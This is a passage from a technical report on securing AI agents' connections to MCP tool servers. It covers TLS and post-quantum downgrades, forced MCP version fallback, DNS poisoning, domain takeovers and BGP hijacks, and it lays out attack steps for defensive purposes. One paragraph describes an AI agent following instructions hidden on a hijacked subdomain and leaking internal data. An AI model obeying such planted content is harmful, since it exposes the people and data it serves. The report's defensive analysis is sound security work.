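The last eight bytes of the server's random value are the letters `DOWNGRD` followed by the number 1. A server that supports TLS 1.3 writes them when it negotiates TLS 1.2, and changes the final byte to 0 for older versions. A server that received the client's offer of TLS 1.3 intact should never send this marker, so a client that made the offer and sees the marker aborts before sending the token. If the attacker overwrites the marker, the server's signature no longer matches the random value, and the client also aborts.

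The marker gives no such protection when TLS 1.2 uses an old key exchange in which the client encrypts a secret with the server's RSA public key, because the server signs nothing. The protection also depends on software handling the marker correctly. A test in Mozilla's bug tracker caught a server that failed to set it for TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Client developers can test their own software with a Haskell TLS library on the package archive Hackage, which has a debugging option that forces an older version and still sends the marker. A correct client should refuse to connect.

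### Post-quantum key exchange

A connection can use TLS 1.3 and still have a key exchange that a future attacker could break. The usual exchange, X25519, relies on an elliptic-curve problem that a large quantum computer could solve, although no one has publicly shown a feasible way to solve it on ordinary computers. Post-quantum cryptography uses problems that should resist both kinds of computer. NIST, the US standards agency, chose ML-KEM, which relies on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The client sends an ML-KEM public key, the server uses it to encrypt a random secret, and only the client can decrypt that secret.

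TLS combines the two methods in a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, define its shared secret as the two separate secrets joined together:

> shared secret (64 bytes) = ML-KEM secret (32 bytes) ‖ X25519 secret (32 bytes)

TLS derives the connection's keys from all 64 bytes, so the exchange remains secure as long as either method does. The client's key share grows from 32 bytes to 1,216, and the server's from 32 to 1,120.

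An attacker might delete the hybrid key exchange from the client's first message so that the server chooses plain X25519. The handshake would then fail, because the server would sign a transcript without the hybrid and the client would check the signature against its own transcript, which includes it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues stress that their security analysis depends on this transcript, and that the same combination may not be safe in other protocols. TLS 1.2 has no hybrid key exchange, so setting the minimum version to 1.2 or earlier also makes it possible for a connection to lose the hybrid.

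The transcript is no protection if the server doesn't support the hybrid. The two sides then agree on X25519 without any error, and an eavesdropper who records the encrypted packets has both halves of the exchange. If X25519 fails in ten years, the eavesdropper can compute the secret for that connection and decrypt everything in it. Fresh keys for each connection don't prevent this, because each connection's halves are in the recording too. Most access tokens will have expired by then, but Dana Ruiz's records may still be sensitive, and an API key that nobody has changed will still work.

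About 70% of browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, already used ML-KEM, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). That figure is weak evidence about agents, because their HTTP libraries depend on the underlying TLS software. OpenSSL, which Node.js and most copies of Python use, has offered the ML-KEM hybrid by default since version 3.5 in April 2025, so an agent in an old container image may not offer it.

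### The warnings of December 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by its model Claude, on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), had seen the results two weeks earlier. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG estimates that the attack would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations even for the smallest version of ML-KEM, far more than earlier attacks need. The advantage appears only as one parameter of the lattice grows, and ML-KEM fixes that parameter at 256. The panel expects the attack to improve and doesn't know whether improvements will threaten the standard. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster.

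On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to find and remove several common algorithms, without saying that anyone had broken them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's lattice work. Its chief technology officer would not name the algorithms involved and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

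The NSA's instructions single out elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521, and leave out RSA. From this, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit curves, which include X25519 and the widely used P-256, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, cautions that the NSA typically approves only one algorithm in each broad family, so an algorithm's absence from its list doesn't show that it is insecure.

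Valsorda's reading is plausible, given the sudden urgency, but it is still a guess. Either way, the hybrid is better than X25519 alone, so a developer can adopt it without settling the question. If Valsorda is right, the X25519 half adds less protection than its designers intended, and the connection depends mainly on ML-KEM. An organisation that controls both ends could choose SecP384r1MLKEM1024, which combines the larger P-384 curve with the strongest version of ML-KEM. This also fits CIRG's advice to use the highest security level each application can support.

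Certificates are harder to fix. The hybrid key exchange protects recorded traffic, but the server still usually proves its identity with a conventional signature. An attacker who could forge that signature during a handshake could impersonate the server or remove the hybrid key exchange unnoticed. Valsorda wants organisations to move their private certificate authorities to ML-DSA, NIST's post-quantum signature standard, or to 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 if they can't use ML-DSA yet. A new certificate isn't enough, because an attacker can exploit any old vulnerable authority that the client still trusts.

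### Settings and their costs

| Route | Client setting | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS stripping | Accept only `https://` addresses; refuse redirects to `http://` | Servers without TLS, and servers that build redirects incorrectly behind a gateway |
| TLS version downgrade | Minimum TLS 1.3: `ssl.TLSVersion.TLSv1_3` as a context's `minimum_version` in Python, or `minVersion: 'TLSv1.3'` in Node.js | Servers and traffic-inspection products that support only TLS 1.2 |
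| Key exchange without post-quantum protection | Offer only hybrid groups, through `set_groups` in Python 3.15 or `ecdhCurve` in Node.js | Every server that lacks the hybrid |

A company can apply all three to its own tool servers, because it can upgrade them first. For outside servers, TLS 1.3 should be the default, with TLS 1.2 allowed only for named servers that need it. TLS 1.2 is still used, although the current TLS standard, by Rescorla, makes its specification obsolete. Requiring the hybrid key exchange everywhere would still cut an agent off from too many services. It's more practical to offer it to every server, record which key exchange each connection used, and require it for servers that handle data with long-term value.

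Offering the hybrid can break connections through old equipment, because its larger key often pushes the client's first message past the roughly 1,400 bytes that fit in one packet, and some servers and firewalls fail when the message arrives in two. The developer may see only a dropped connection and respond by making the client retry without the hybrid. An attacker could then remove the post-quantum protection by dropping packets, as with the old browser retries. Any exception should apply only to the server that needs it, and a person should add it after finding the cause.

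## Fallback to older versions of the Model Context Protocol

Once TLS has encrypted the connection, the client and the tool server agree on a version of MCP through ordinary messages inside it. TLS 1.3 protects its own negotiation with a signed transcript, but MCP has no equivalent, so anyone who can alter its messages can also alter the choice of version.

### How the two sides agree on a version

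Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) divides the protocol's revisions into two eras. Legacy revisions, up to and including 2025-11-25, use an opening handshake. In modern revisions, from 2026-07-28 on, every request includes the protocol version. A program that supports both eras is called "dual-era".

In the legacy handshake, the client sends an `initialize` request with a version it supports, normally its latest. According to Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), a server that supports this version must answer with the same one. Otherwise it answers with another version, normally its own latest, and the client should disconnect if it can't use that. Suppose the sales agent's client supports everything up to 2025-11-25 and the customer server stops at 2025-06-18:

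```text
Client:  initialize, protocolVersion 2025-11-25
Server:  result, protocolVersion 2025-06-18
Client:  notifications/initialized
Client:  tools/list, with the header MCP-Protocol-Version: 2025-06-18
```

The client can't determine whether the server is really that old. An attacker who can edit the messages could have lowered the version in the client's request to 2025-06-18, and a newer server that still supports that version would have to accept it. The server's reply would then look the same as an ordinary counter-offer.

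In *DCeption* (2026), researchers did this to electric-car chargers. They placed themselves between a car and a charger and selected a connection without TLS. Both devices supported two protocols, DIN and ISO 15118-2, and the car preferred DIN. The researchers replaced the car's request with one that listed only ISO 15118-2, so the devices used that. They point out that an attacker can also force a newer version, which is useful if only the newer one has a particular bug.

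In the modern revision, a server that doesn't support the version stated in a request must return an `UnsupportedProtocolVersionError` listing the versions it supports, and the client should retry with a version both support. Every modern server must also answer a `server/discover` call, which returns its supported versions, capabilities and identity. Clients may make this call first, or send a tool call without it and handle any error.

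The only modern revision so far is 2026-07-28, so an attacker can downgrade a client only to the legacy handshake. A dual-era server chooses its behaviour from how the client opens the connection, so a client that opens with `initialize` gets a legacy connection even if the server is fully upgraded.

### Authorization from revision to revision

MCP launched without an authorization framework (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The table follows the official changelogs for Model Context Protocol (2025) and its later revisions.

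| Revision | Change to authorization | What a connection under older rules may lack |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | None: developers devised their own | Not applicable |
| 2025-03-26 | A framework based on the OAuth 2.1 login standard | A standard way to obtain tokens |
| 2025-06-18 | Servers publish which login server they use; clients must name the tool server a token is for | Protection against a malicious server that collects tokens meant for another |
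| 2025-11-25 | Support for OpenID Connect discovery; users can grant permissions in stages; a new recommended way to register clients | A standard way to start with few permissions and request more later |
| 2026-07-28 | Clients must check the login server's identity when a login response includes it, and must not reuse one login server's credentials with another; the older registration method is deprecated | Protection against a substituted login server |

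Model Context Protocol only recommends that login servers include their identity, in a value called `iss`, so clients can't perform the newest identity check when the value is missing.

Besides affecting login, a fallback brings back session identifiers, which attackers could steal, and again lets the server send its own requests to the client during a tool call.

### The three modes of the TypeScript client

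Most developers leave version negotiation to a software development kit (SDK), a library for building clients and servers. The MCP project maintains official SDKs in several languages. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the TypeScript client has three modes:

| Mode | First message | Dual-era server | Legacy-only server | Modern-only server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `legacy` (the default) | `initialize` | Legacy connection | Legacy connection | Fails |
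| `auto` | `server/discover` | Modern connection | Falls back to a legacy connection | Modern connection |
| `pin: '2026-07-28'` | `server/discover` | Modern connection | Refuses to connect | Modern connection |

A developer who installs the new SDK and keeps the default setting therefore gets a client that never requests the new version. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that all four top-tier SDKs supported that version by the end of its first day. But SDK support is poor evidence of how many connections use the new version.

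The cautious default avoids delays with old servers. The project's debugging tool, the MCP Inspector, also starts in legacy mode because a discovery call stalls on old stdio servers that never reply, according to Model Context Protocol. The TypeScript documentation advises against `auto` as the default for command-line tools that start a new server each time, since every run could wait for the full timeout.

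The official Python and Ruby clients use automatic fallback by default. Pinning a version works differently in Python than in TypeScript. According to the Python edition of Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, a pinned client starts using 2026-07-28 without a discovery call, so it doesn't check that the server supports that version. A legacy server may reject the first request, ignore it, or even process a tool call under the old rules. A Python developer who wants confirmation can connect in automatic mode, read `client.protocol_version`, and disconnect before any tool call if the value isn't 2026-07-28.

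### Which replies count as evidence of an old server

In `auto` mode, the TypeScript client has to decide what each reply to its discovery call, or probe, means. *Protocol versions* and Model Context Protocol's *client/probeClassifier* set out these rules:

| Reply to the probe | Over HTTP | Over stdio |
|---|---|---|
| A discovery result, or a version error, that lists a modern version the client supports | Modern server | Modern server |
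| An error that the modern protocol doesn't define | Legacy server | Legacy server |
| Status 400 with an empty or unfamiliar body | Legacy server | Not applicable |
| Silence until the timeout | Connection error | Legacy server |
| A closed connection | Connection error | Legacy server |
| Status 401 or 403 | Login or permission problem | Not applicable |
| Status 500 or above | Server failure | Not applicable |
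| A success status with an unusable body | Connection error | Not applicable |

A 401 or 403 response does not reveal which protocol version the server supports, because the login check may reject the request before the MCP software receives it. If the client can log in, it does so and then probes again. A server failure does not reveal the version either, since servers that support the newer protocol can also crash.

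Over stdio, unlike over a network, getting no reply to a probe suggests that the server is old, because the message can't be lost in transit. Many old servers ignore anything that arrives before `initialize`, and old servers built with the official Rust SDK exit. The TypeScript client therefore launches a second, disposable copy of the server for the probe, so that the real one keeps running.

Treating a dropped HTTP connection as an error also has a security benefit. The specification for Bitcoin's newer, encrypted transport instead encourages software to retry with the old unencrypted protocol if the other side disconnects at once. *Security Analysis of Bitcoin's V2 Transport Protocol* (2026) describes how an attacker on the network can exploit this without forging anything inside the encrypted protocol. The attacker injects a packet that closes the connection during the key exchange, and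 the software reconnects without encryption.

The MCP specification is looser than the TypeScript client. Its general rule is that a recognised modern reply identifies a modern server and "anything else identifies a legacy server". A developer who applied that rule literally would treat an outage as proof that the server is a legacy one. The Python documentation describes fallback after a failed probe but doesn't list which HTTP failures qualify. Python developers can find out how their client handles an outage by cutting the connection during a probe.

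Even under the stricter rules, a client can misidentify a server's version when nobody is attacking. A firewall that doesn't recognise the new headers might return a bare 400, and the client would then treat the modern server behind it as an old one.

### Cached verdicts

Because the probe adds a round trip, the specification recommends that clients remember the result. Over HTTP, they should store it for each origin (scheme, host name and port). They may keep it across restarts and should probe again if the assumption "later fails".

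A client that mistakes a modern server for a legacy one may never see an error, because an upgraded dual-era server still answers `initialize`. Model Context Protocol's *Gateways and worker fleets* says that a stale legacy verdict "succeeds silently forever". If the client instead mistakes a legacy server for a modern one, its first request fails.

Suppose a company's gateway probes the customer server in July and records it as legacy. In August the server's operator upgrades it. Every tool call still works, no error appears in the logs, and the gateway keeps using protocol version 2025-11-25 indefinitely. The same happens if the stored result came from a forged reply, or from a stdio server that started too slowly to answer before the timeout. If many worker processes share the stored result, they all stay on the old version.

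In the TypeScript SDK, the application that stores the verdict has to expire it. The example code in the documentation discards verdicts after 24 hours, and the client then probes again in `auto` mode. This limits how long a false verdict lasts, but each probe gives an attacker another chance to forge the reply. Keeping modern verdicts longer than legacy ones makes sense, because a client that starts from a modern verdict sends no probe and reports an error if the verdict is wrong.

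The application should also store verdicts under the full origin, as the specification recommends. If it used only the host name, a verdict forged on an `http://` address could later apply to the same server's `https://` address.

### Forcing a fallback

Suppose the sales agent's client is in `auto` mode, the customer server is dual-era, and someone has configured the address as `http://crm.example.com/mcp`. An attacker on the café network can force the old version in four steps:

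1. The client sends `server/discover`, and the attacker stops it from reaching the server.
2. The attacker replies with status 400 and an empty body.
3. The client concludes that the server is old and sends `initialize`, which the attacker forwards.
4. The real server answers under a legacy revision, and the application stores the verdict.

If TLS is sound, the attacker can't forge the reply in step 2. They can block the probe, but a TypeScript client running in Node.js then reports an error. A relay can forge the reply because it decrypts the traffic, and so can a false server with a genuine certificate for the domain.

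Anyone who can forge the reply can already read the access token and rewrite the customer's record, so the fallback gives them little while they remain on the connection. It is useful to them mainly because it can last after they have gone. After the laptop leaves the café, the application keeps using the older revision because it has stored the result.

The documented rules suggest two ways to trigger a fallback even over sound TLS. One affects clients that run in a web browser. When the browser blocks a cross-site request to the server, the TypeScript client treats the server as a legacy one, because many old servers don't permit the new headers. But scripts can't see why such a request failed, and a broken connection can produce the same kind of error. An attacker who cuts the connection during the probe might therefore trigger the fallback without forging anything.

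The second route involves the local bridges that make a remote server look like a stdio server. If an attacker blocks the bridge's network traffic, the bridge may not respond to the client's probe, or may return its own error. Under the stdio rules, the client treats either outcome as a sign of a legacy server. If the attacker then lets the traffic through, the bridge can carry the client's `initialize` request to the real server. Neither route appears to have been tested publicly. Bridge developers could prevent the second by having the bridge store the result once the remote server is known to be modern, and answer the probe from that. The bridge could instead exit with a clear network error before the client starts to negotiate, but this works only if the client doesn't treat the exit as a sign of a legacy server, so answering from a stored result is the better choice.

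Searches of news, the web and research papers up to December 2026 found no public report of an attack that forces MCP version fallback. The closest discussion is by Maloyan and Namiot (2026), who propose that clients remember a server's earlier security credentials so that someone in the middle can't remove them later. The three protocol-level weaknesses they identify in MCP concern false claims about permissions, requests from servers to the client's model, and trust between servers. The lack of reported attacks is only mildly reassuring, because the modern revision is four months old and a victim of forced fallback would look like any other client that hadn't upgraded in a server's logs.

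### The version spoken and the protection enforced

A legacy connection can still have a strong login. Under any revision, a server may demand a token, check that it was issued for that server, and reject it if it has expired. The TypeScript documentation lists all the differences between the eras in a single table, which covers connection set-up, notifications, cancellation and error handling but not authorization.

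If the server requires a login when the probe arrives, a client in `auto` mode logs in before it determines the era, so a forged fallback reply comes too late to weaken that login. The history of the authorization rules therefore shows what older software may lack, but up-to-date software doesn't necessarily switch off its newer checks when it uses an older revision.

New software doesn't guarantee that the checks take place either. On 20 October 2026 the MCP project published five security advisories for its TypeScript SDK. One of them, CVE-2026-111771, concerns servers that accepted tokens issued for a different service, according to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026). The flaw affected versions 1.6.0 to 1.31.0 of the old package and 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 of the new one. To fix it, the operator has to change a setting as well as install the patched version.

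According to *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), in June 2025 MCP began requiring servers to check whom a token was for. The study suggests that rapid changes to the rules may help explain why real servers follow them so unevenly. Upgrading is still sensible, but it can introduce new bugs. Another of the October flaws, which could deliver one client's responses to a different client, affected only the new package.

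Falling back to an older version is dangerous when a protection depends on the version in use. Suppose the customer server's operator exempts legacy clients from login so that an old integration keeps working. An attacker can then connect with their own client, open with `initialize`, and get in without a token and without intercepting the sales agent's connection. A gateway has a similar weakness if it decides which tools to allow from headers copied out of the message, because servers on older versions don't have to check that the headers match the body. The specification advises such gateways to reject older versions.

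Operators can test for this weakness by calling their server with no token, with an expired token and with a token for another service, once in each era. All six calls should fail.

### Refusing older versions

For servers that a company runs itself, the simplest protection is to upgrade them and pin the clients to MCP version 2026-07-28. In TypeScript, removing every legacy revision from the client's list of supported versions has the same effect. Neither setting verifies the server's identity, and an attacker who controls the connection can also use the modern protocol, so TLS is still needed.

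Servers can also refuse legacy clients. The TypeScript SDK has an option for this, `legacy: 'reject'`, and so does the hosting service described in Cloudflare's *Migrate to MCP SDK v2*. Both accept legacy clients by default. The Python SDK has no such option; according to Model Context Protocol's *Serving legacy clients*, "both eras are always on". But it uses the version header to decide how to handle each request, so an operator could put a proxy in front of the server that passes only requests marked 2026-07-28.

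A server that refuses legacy clients also doesn't have to store sessions for them. By default, a Python server process holds at most 10,000 legacy sessions and closes each after 30 minutes without activity. An attacker who can open that many could lock out new legacy clients, but not modern clients, which have no sessions.

A server that refuses the legacy protocol doesn't fully protect its clients, because an attacker in the middle could use the legacy protocol with the client and the modern one with the server, and translate between them. *DCeption* notes the same possibility for cars and chargers. The refusal does stop an attacker who forges one reply and forwards everything else, because the client's `initialize` request then fails visibly.

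### The case for keeping fallback

Refusing old versions can break a lot of working software. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that many organisations don't control every client that uses their servers, and that their teams upgrade at different times. A legacy client can't switch to the modern protocol by itself, so a server that rejects it cuts it off until someone updates it. The same applies to newly built TypeScript clients that keep the default setting. Agents that connect to other people's servers can also lose access, because a client pinned to the modern protocol can't use a server whose owner hasn't upgraded.

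MCP's twelve-month deprecation policy is not a timetable for this change, although Kale writes that it keeps the new revision's changes in place until at least mid-2027. Stacklok, which sells MCP software, warns in its *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP Spec Update* (2026) against treating the policy as a one-year guarantee that legacy clients and servers will work together.

Stacklok's reading fits the policy better. According to Model Context Protocol, the policy covers individual features marked as deprecated. These stay in the specification for at least twelve months, or ninety days in an expedited case, before a later revision may remove them. The July revision removed the opening handshake without this deprecation period. The policy does not require operators to accept legacy clients until July 2027, or to stop accepting them then.

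Operators therefore need to set their own end date for legacy connections. Stacklok recommends starting with an inventory of every server and its clients, including the SDK and protocol version each one uses. An operator can then log which clients still open with `initialize`, ask their owners to upgrade, and reject legacy connections once the important clients have upgraded. In the meantime, agents can use `auto` for outside servers and record whether each connection is modern or legacy, which the TypeScript client reports through `getProtocolEra()`. If a previously modern server appears to be legacy, the client should stop and alert someone before sending a tool call.

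## Redirection through DNS and internet routing

A client that accepts only the newest version of MCP can still connect to the wrong machine. An attacker far from the agent's network can change the address that `crm.example.com` resolves to, or divert packets on their way to the right address. The attacker's gain depends mainly on whether they can also get a valid certificate for the name, because a client that checks certificates will otherwise refuse to connect.

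### Forged answers to a resolver

A DNS resolver caches each answer it gets from a domain's name servers for a time specified in the answer, often minutes or hours. If an attacker gets a false answer into the cache, the resolver directs everyone who looks up that domain to the attacker's machine until the entry expires.

Most DNS questions and answers travel as single UDP packets, and a sender can put a false return address on a UDP packet. The resolver accepts the first answer that matches its question, including a 16-bit query number. An attacker who can't see the question has to guess this number before the real answer arrives. If *n* forged answers arrive in time, each with a different number, the chance of success is:

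> *P* = *n* / 65,536

With 1,000 forged answers, the attacker's chance of winning is about 1.5%. After a failed attempt, the attacker used to have a long wait, because the resolver cached the real answer. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky showed that an attacker could avoid the wait by making the resolver look up invented names, such as `a1.example.com` and `a2.example.com`, each of which starts a new race. The forged answers also name a false server for the whole of `example.com`, so the attacker needs to win only once. At 1.5% per race, the attacker has an even chance of a win after about 45 races, which take less than five seconds at ten races a second.

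Resolvers now also send each question from a random port, and the answer must come back to the same port. Hubert and van Mook (2009), in *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers*, set out this defence as an internet standard. With about 64,500 ports to choose from, the odds become:

> *P* = *n* / (65,536 × 64,512) ≈ *n* / 4.2 billion

An attacker who sends 1,000 forged answers per race now needs 2.9 million races for a 50% chance of success. At ten races a second, that takes more than three days and almost three billion packets, which an attentive operator should notice.

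These odds hold only if the attacker can't predict the two numbers. *One (Thread) Can Keep a (PRNG) Secret, but not Two* (2026) recounts that in 2012 researchers found that Android used weak randomness to choose both, and that others later found that Linux's source ports were predictable. Developers have since fixed both problems.

In October 2025 the same kind of weakness turned up in BIND, one of the most widely used resolver programs. According to *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) by ISC, which develops BIND, an attacker could in some circumstances predict both the port and the query number, and so would not need billions of guesses. ISC rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10.

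ISC disclosed another flaw with the same rating that day. BIND was too lenient about which records it accepted in an answer, so an attacker could insert false ones that affected later lookups (ISC's *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025) lists the affected versions). The resolver Unbound had a related problem. According to NLnet Labs' *Unbound 1.24.1 released* (2025), extra records in a forged reply could change which name servers Unbound treated as responsible for a domain. NLnet Labs, which develops Unbound, said the problem affected several makers' resolvers.

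ISC knew of no attacks when it published the two BIND flaws. A week later, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ISC BIND security advisory (AV25-693)* (2025) reported that a working demonstration of the unsolicited-records flaw was public. Operators can fix both flaws by upgrading to BIND 9.18.41, 9.20.15 or 9.21.14, or a later release in the same series. Unbound's operators should check their version too, because MITRE's *CVE-2025-11411* lists 1.24.2 as the first fixed release, one later than the release NLnet Labs announced on the day ISC published the BIND flaws. An agent's developer usually can't see which program the user's internet provider runs, let alone update it.

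### Attacks close to the agent

A malicious program on the agent's machine can make guessing easier. Many Linux systems run a small local resolver, systemd-resolved, which forwards queries to a larger one. *Cross User/App Network Attacks* (2026) describes an attack in which the program triggers a lookup, works out which port the local resolver used, and sends the port number to an accomplice elsewhere. The accomplice then has to guess only the 16-bit query number, so the odds are the same as in 2008.

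This matters for agents because their users often install local tool servers written by strangers. Such a server could act as the malicious program and redirect connections the agent tries to make to other, honest servers. This is an inference from how the attack works, since the researchers did not test tool servers.

An attacker who runs the resolver, such as the owner of a rogue access point, doesn't need to guess and can answer every query for `crm.example.com` with their own address. Shen and colleagues describe a similar scenario, in which an attacker compromises a DNS server and points a trusted domain at a malicious tool server. They recommend that MCP registries store a public key or certificate for each server, which clients can check before connecting. This would help even if the attacker had obtained a genuine certificate, provided the registry had stored the server's key before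 the attack.

### Taking over the name itself

A forged DNS answer affects only the resolver that accepts it, but an attacker who logs in to the account that manages `example.com` can change the answer for everyone.

A company normally has an account with a registrar, which sells and renews the domain, and perhaps another with a DNS provider, which runs the name servers. *Domijn* (2026), a study of registrars' security, reports that an intruder in the registrar account can switch the domain to their own name servers, transfer it away from its owner, receive its email, including password resets, and request TLS certificates. The owner of a Dutch `.nl` domain may get an email about a change, but usually only after it has taken effect. An optional service called .nl Control tightly limits such changes. Many other registries sell a comparable registry lock, which is worth its cost for a domain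 whose tool server holds customer data.

An attacker can sometimes take over a tool server's address without breaking into anything. If the server's operator stops paying for its domain, the registration lapses, and anyone can register the name after a process that takes about 80 days for most international domains. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) describes buyers who watch for valuable names and register them as soon as they become available. The new owner can run an MCP server at the old address and legitimately get a certificate for it.

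A company can also renew the domain but forget to renew its DNS service. Krebs on Security, a security news site, describes "Sitting Duck" domains, whose owners use a separate DNS provider that no longer has records for the name. If that provider lets a new customer add a domain without proving ownership, an attacker can open an account and start answering DNS queries for it. One domain hijacked this way was `anti-phishing.org`, which the Anti-Phishing Working Group had registered in 2003.

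*Risky Bizness*, a 2021 study, found a more unusual way to hijack domains. Domains often depend on name servers in somebody else's domain. When that other domain is due for deletion, its registrar may rename the name servers to get around a rule that blocks the deletion. If the new name belongs to a domain that nobody has registered, an attacker can register that domain and answer DNS queries for every domain that still depends on the renamed server. *Risky Bizness* explains that the dependent domains become exposed without any mistake by their owners or any break-in by an attacker.

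Cloud hosting has made another kind of leftover common. A dangling record is a DNS record that still points to a resource its owner has given up. Bachu (2026), in *Dangling DNS*, gives an example from Microsoft's Azure cloud:

```text
analytics.mycompany.com  ->  analytics.azurewebsites.net
```

A team deletes the Azure app but leaves this record in place. Months later an attacker creates a new app called `analytics`, Azure assigns it the same address, and the company's subdomain now leads to the attacker's app. Some cloud platforms add random characters to new addresses, which makes an old one hard to reclaim. Older records and other platforms may lack this protection. APNIC's *Unravelling the threat of hosting-based domain takeovers* (2024) notes that such takeovers have led to breaches at major companies such as Microsoft.

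In Bachu's example, an AI agent then opens a page on the captured subdomain, follows instructions hidden in it, and gives internal information to the attacker. Akamai, which sells a product for finding dangling records, published the article, and it reports no actual incident. Still, the danger is plausible, and a captured tool server would be worse than a captured web page. The attacker wouldn't have to hide any instructions, because the agent would request the tool descriptions and load them into the model's context.

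### False routes

Even when DNS gives the right address, a false BGP announcement can send packets to the wrong network. Each large network announces blocks of addresses to its neighbours, which pass the announcements on and by default have no way to check them.

On 24 April 2018, attackers used a false announcement to impersonate Amazon's DNS service, Route 53. As Naik, in *Anatomy of a BGP Hijack on Amazon's Route 53 DNS Service*, explains, the announcement came from eNet, a small internet provider in Columbus, Ohio, and at least two other networks passed it on:

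```text
Amazon:  205.251.192.0/23   covers 205.251.192.0 to 205.251.193.255
False:   205.251.193.0/24   covers 205.251.193.0 to 205.251.193.255
```

The number after the slash is how many leading bits of the address are fixed, so a larger number means a smaller block. Routers use the route for the smallest block that contains the destination. A packet for 205.251.193.10 matches both routes, but any router that has received the false route will use it, however close Amazon's real servers are.

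The attackers' DNS server answered queries for MyEtherWallet, a website for managing cryptocurrency, and ignored all others. This caused errors at Instagram and CNN, whose domains also used Route 53. Amazon restored the service within a couple of hours, but by then the attackers had reportedly stolen more than $150,000 from MyEtherWallet's users. The fake site had no certificate that browsers trusted, and its victims had clicked past a warning. An agent that refused to connect without a trusted certificate would have been safe from this attack.

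On 20 June 2025 a network announced routes without authorisation for several DNS root servers, which direct resolvers to the servers for `.com` and other top-level domains. The false routes lasted about 90 minutes, according to IETF's *Preventing Internet Route Hijack with SIDRops Technology* (2025), and sent queries from some systems in the surrounding region to unauthorised root servers that gave false answers. A false root server can misdirect a lookup for any name not already in the resolver's cache.

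The following month, attackers impersonated a small Indonesian internet provider, using false documents and a domain name that resembled the real one, and persuaded a multinational network company to accept routes in the provider's name. They then announced addresses belonging to LACNIC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Latin America and the Caribbean, in three hijacks lasting about 20, 15 and 5 minutes. LACNIC learned of the hijacks because a user's email had not arrived. Their short duration and limited reach suggest that the attackers were testing how far their routes would spread.

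A few minutes is plenty of time to attack an agent that makes a tool call every few seconds. It is also enough time to obtain a certificate.

Many tool servers may share the same routes. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that 65 of 76 reachable remote MCP servers were in Cloudflare's network, and warns that a single routing attack on that network could affect most of them. But most of the sample came from one hosting platform, Smithery, which hosted 56 of the 76 servers. A false route also captures a particular block of addresses, not a company's whole network. The result shows that many servers on one platform could fail together, but it is weak evidence about tool servers elsewhere.

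### What a certificate check stops

If the customer server's address begins with `http://`, or the client ignores certificate errors, every one of these redirections succeeds completely. With proper checks, the outcome depends on how the attacker redirected the client:

| Redirection | Who follows it | Can the attacker get a genuine certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged answer in a resolver's cache | Users of that resolver | Usually not, because certificate authorities use their own resolvers |
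| Hostile local resolver | Machines on that network | No |
| Stolen registrar or DNS account | Everyone | Yes |
| Expired domain that the attacker registers | Everyone | Yes, as the lawful owner |
| Record pointing at a released cloud resource | Everyone who uses that subdomain | Usually yes |
| False BGP route | Networks that accept the route | Only if the authority's checks also follow it |

Certificate authorities issue most certificates after automatically testing whether the applicant controls the domain. The authority gives the applicant a random token to publish at a set path on the website or in a DNS record. It then looks up the domain, fetches the token and issues the certificate if the token matches. The website test usually starts over plain HTTP, since a new site may not have a certificate yet. An attacker who can redirect the authority's request can therefore pass the test.

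In February 2022, thieves stole about $1.9 million from users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. KLAYswap's web pages loaded a script from a server run by Kakao, a large internet company. According to the South Korean security firm S2W, the thieves used BGP to divert traffic for Kakao's server, obtained a genuine certificate for its domain name from the authority ZeroSSL, and served an altered script over HTTPS. The script sent users' transactions to the thieves. Browsers showed no warning, and nobody had broken into KLAYswap's or Kakao's servers.

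An agent would also have accepted that certificate. It resembles KLAYswap's pages, too, because it loads tool descriptions from other companies' servers and acts on them. A client that had pinned the server's key would have refused the connection, but pinning can cause outages.

An attacker may also hold a certificate left over from an earlier owner of the domain. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026. At any one time, about 2.7% were still valid even though the domain's registration had ended. They call these certificates zombies. The share is probably lower across the whole web, because new domains are unusually short-lived. Half of the zombies that ended during the study had lasted 75 days or more, and certificate authorities had revoked only 4.3%. More than 7,300 were still in use on servers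 after someone else had registered the domain.

If a company buys a second-hand domain for its tool server, the previous owner may still hold an unexpired certificate and be able to impersonate the server for a few months. They would also need to redirect its traffic, for instance with a forged DNS answer. Before putting the server into service, the company can look up unexpired certificates in public logs and ask the certificate authorities to revoke them.

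### Making false certificates harder to get

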